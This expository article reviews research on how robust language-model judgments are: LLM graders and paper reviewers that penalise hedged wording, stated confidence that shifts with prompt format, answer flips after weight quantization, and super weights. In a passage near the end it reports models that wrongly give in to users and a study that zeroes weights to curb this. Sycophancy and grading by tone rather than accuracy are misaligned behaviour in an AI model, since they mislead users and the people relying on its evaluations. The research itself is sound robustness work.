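Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grade should depend on an answer's accuracy rather than its tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave graders a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0 percent of GPT-4's correct answers as originally written, but only 47.8 percent after the researchers added expressions of doubt. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8 to 91.8 percent, and the added doubt did not sway human graders. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models that scored job interviews gave confident answers an average of 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610.

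Newer models still have this bias when they review long documents. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six models reviewed both versions, and the researchers counted a rating above 4.5 out of 10 as an acceptance. The table shows the percentage of papers for which a model accepted only one version.

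| Reviewer | Only the confident version | Only the hedged version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 | 2.8 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.1 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| GLM4.7 | 19.6 | 7.9 | 11.7 |

The other two models accepted nearly every paper, so their decisions hardly ever changed, but they too tended to rate the confident version higher.

The difference is a better measure of bias than the total number of changed decisions. Gemini changed its decision on about a quarter of the papers, more than Claude did, but its ratings also varied widely when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly. Random variation is about equally likely to favour either version, so subtracting one column from the other largely removes it. Claude's reviews were much steadier, and most of its changed decisions favoured confidence.

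The hedged versions also differed more from the originals, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores for all three models tested, but adding emphatic words to the hedged versions did not reliably raise them. The bias therefore seems to be mainly against expressions of doubt.

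A human reviewer might defend some of this, since authors often hedge when their evidence is weak. But the reviewer could assess the evidence in the paper directly, and it was supposed to be the same in both versions. An automated check of factual consistency gave the hedged versions a lower score, 0.895 against 0.965 for the confident ones. Removing the hedging expressions raised the score to 0.935, so the rewriting may have slightly changed the content as well as the tone.

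### Does a model's stated confidence stay the same?

MYCIN attached a certainty measure to each conclusion. A language model has no such built-in measure for a whole answer, but a user can ask it how confident it is. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if this confidence is about the state of the world, the model must give the same number to two wordings with the same meaning.

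A model's stated confidence may be more sensitive to how the prompt asks for the confidence than to how it asks for the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence had an average robustness score of 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for the answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for the confidence. A higher score means the confidence changed less.

*Look It Up* (2025) reports a reassuring result for stronger models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet rated their confidence from 0 to 1 on 100 questions, with two wordings of the request, and the two sets of ratings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But a correlation doesn't change when all the ratings shift by the same amount. Suppose a clinic sends every answer with a confidence below 0.80 to a physician, and all the ratings are between 0.81 and 0.89. If a new wording lowers each rating by 0.10, the correlation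 between the old and new ratings is 1, but the physician has to check every answer instead of none.

Larger format changes are harder to compare. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, or by choosing between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. The paper concludes that stated confidence varies with the format and is not a stable property of the model.

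Part of that variation is unavoidable, because the formats do not measure the same thing. A model with probability p of being right earns p - 2(1 - p) points on average by answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 2/3. It should therefore answer whether it is 70 or 99 percent sure. A fairer test would check whether the model answers when its numerical confidence is above 67 percent and passes when it is below.

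The tests described so far used ordinary rewordings. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, instead searched for synonyms, typos and added phrases that would lower a model's confidence. They found that these edits often changed the answer as well, and that common defences were mostly ineffective or made matters worse. Most of their tests used older models, and searching for the worst edit reveals little about the effect of accidental ones.

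Testers with access to a model's internal probabilities can calculate its confidence without asking the model to state it, but users' suggestions can affect this measure too. Seo and colleagues used the average log-probability of each reply. On the hardest questions, a wrong suggestion from the user raised it almost as much as a right one (0.062 versus 0.076).

### Rounding the weights

Quantization means storing a network's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Developers often store a weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 values, while 4 bits allow only 16 values. Most methods choose the spacing between values separately for each small group of weights. If a group has a spacing of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3.

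Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits repeats the design of Clancey and Cooper's experiment on MYCIN, with billions of weights in place of a few hundred factors. The rounding is about as coarse as in their two mildest trials. Four bits allow 16 values, while their ten-interval scale had 21 values from -1 to 1 and their five-interval scale had 11.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) reports that accuracy after rounding stayed within 1 percent of the original for most of the models, tasks and rounding methods tested. But many individual answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With 4-bit rounding, Llama2-70B had flip rates of 3 to 8 percent, and smaller models usually had higher rates.

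MYCIN was stable in a stronger sense than a rounded language model is, because in its milder trials each patient received the same drugs as before. A rounded model gets about as many answers right as the original, but on a slightly different set of questions. A hospital that switched to the rounded model might therefore see no change in accuracy, even though some patients would receive different advice.

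Researchers have since begun to report flips as well as accuracy, as *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) does for five models and 120 combinations of model and rounding method. Others have looked at which answers flip. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work by Proskurina and colleagues, who found that rounding lowered confidence most on the examples where the original model was already unsure. *Precision on Demand* (2026) examines the same link at each step of a reply, using the probabilities of the possible next tokens. A small error changes the choice only when the two leading tokens are almost equally probable, which also explains the differences between repeated runs at a temperature of zero.

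Both papers make the sensitivity test part of the running system. *One Model, Two Precisions* investigates whether disagreement between two rounded copies of a model can indicate that a particular answer is wrong. *Precision on Demand* uses more precise weights only at the uncertain steps.

### One weight, or a thousand

A model can keep working when all its weights are rounded and still depend on a single one. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. The model could no longer write sensible text, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped to the level of guessing. Removing about 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered its accuracy by only a few percentage points.

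These results are compatible because the perturbations differ in size. Rounding changes each weight slightly, and many of the errors cancel when the network adds up its terms. The sum of 10,000 independent errors is typically about 100 times as large as one of them. Setting a weight to zero removes its whole contribution. The equivalent in MYCIN would be deleting a rule, which Clancey and Cooper did only when rounding turned a factor into 0.

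Not every model seems to have such a weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed the effect in two OLMo models but found no such effect from removing the largest weights in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models it tested. A weight's size alone is a poor guide to its importance, because the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83). A different search might find a critical weight in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models.

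Nobody can test billions of weights one at a time, but a tester can estimate their effects from slopes, as the Draper team did for rules. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find weights that made two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, give in to users. If L measures how improbable the model finds a given reply, setting a weight w to zero changes L by approximately

-w × (slope of L with respect to w).

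The researchers calculated each weight's predicted effect for replies in which the model had wrongly given in. They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary answers, then set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights with the largest predicted effect, about one in ten million of the model's weights.

The models then gave in to users much less often, while their scores on general tests hardly changed. They also accepted corrections from experts, textbooks and tools less often, even when the corrections were right. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights it selected were the same. A tester who measured only general accuracy would have concluded that these weights did not matter.

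### Why a weight is not a rule factor

The factor of 0.8 on RULE037 represents how strongly three observations suggest a family of bacteria, and a physician can argue that it should be 0.7. No expert can say what value an individual weight in a neural network ought to have, even when researchers know what a group of 1,000 weights does. Rushby wanted to know whether a system's advice depended on numbers that its builders could easily have set differently. Training the same network again from a different random start usually gives different weights and similar performance, so the builders never chose the individual values.

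The effect of a small change to a weight also depends on how the weights are scaled. Suppose one unit in a network multiplies a positive input x by a weight w, replaces any negative result with 0, and multiplies what is left by a second weight v. The output is 6x when w = 2 and v = 3, and also when w = 20 and v = 0.3. But adding 0.1 to v raises the output to 6.2x in the first version and to 8x in the second, an increase ten times as large.

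Tests of weights are therefore most useful for engineering decisions, such as whether a copy with rounded weights can replace the original, and much less useful for finding a mistaken judgment that an expert could correct.

Systems that combine a language model with explicitly weighted rules still contain numbers that experts can defend. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, physicians wrote criteria for judging replies and assigned each criterion between -10 and 10 points. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets, and a program adds up the points.

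Rushby's test of rule factors applies directly to such a system. Suppose one criterion gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, another gives 4 for asking about current medicines, and a third deducts 8 for stating a wrong dose. A reply that mentions the ambulance but gets the dose wrong scores 2, and one that only asks about medicines scores 4. If the tester changes the deduction from 8 to 5, the first reply scores 5 and ranks above the second. A physician can judge which order is right and adjust the points. The tester should also rewrite the replies in a more hesitant tone, because the model that applies the criteria may have the same bias against doubt as the models that reviewed papers.
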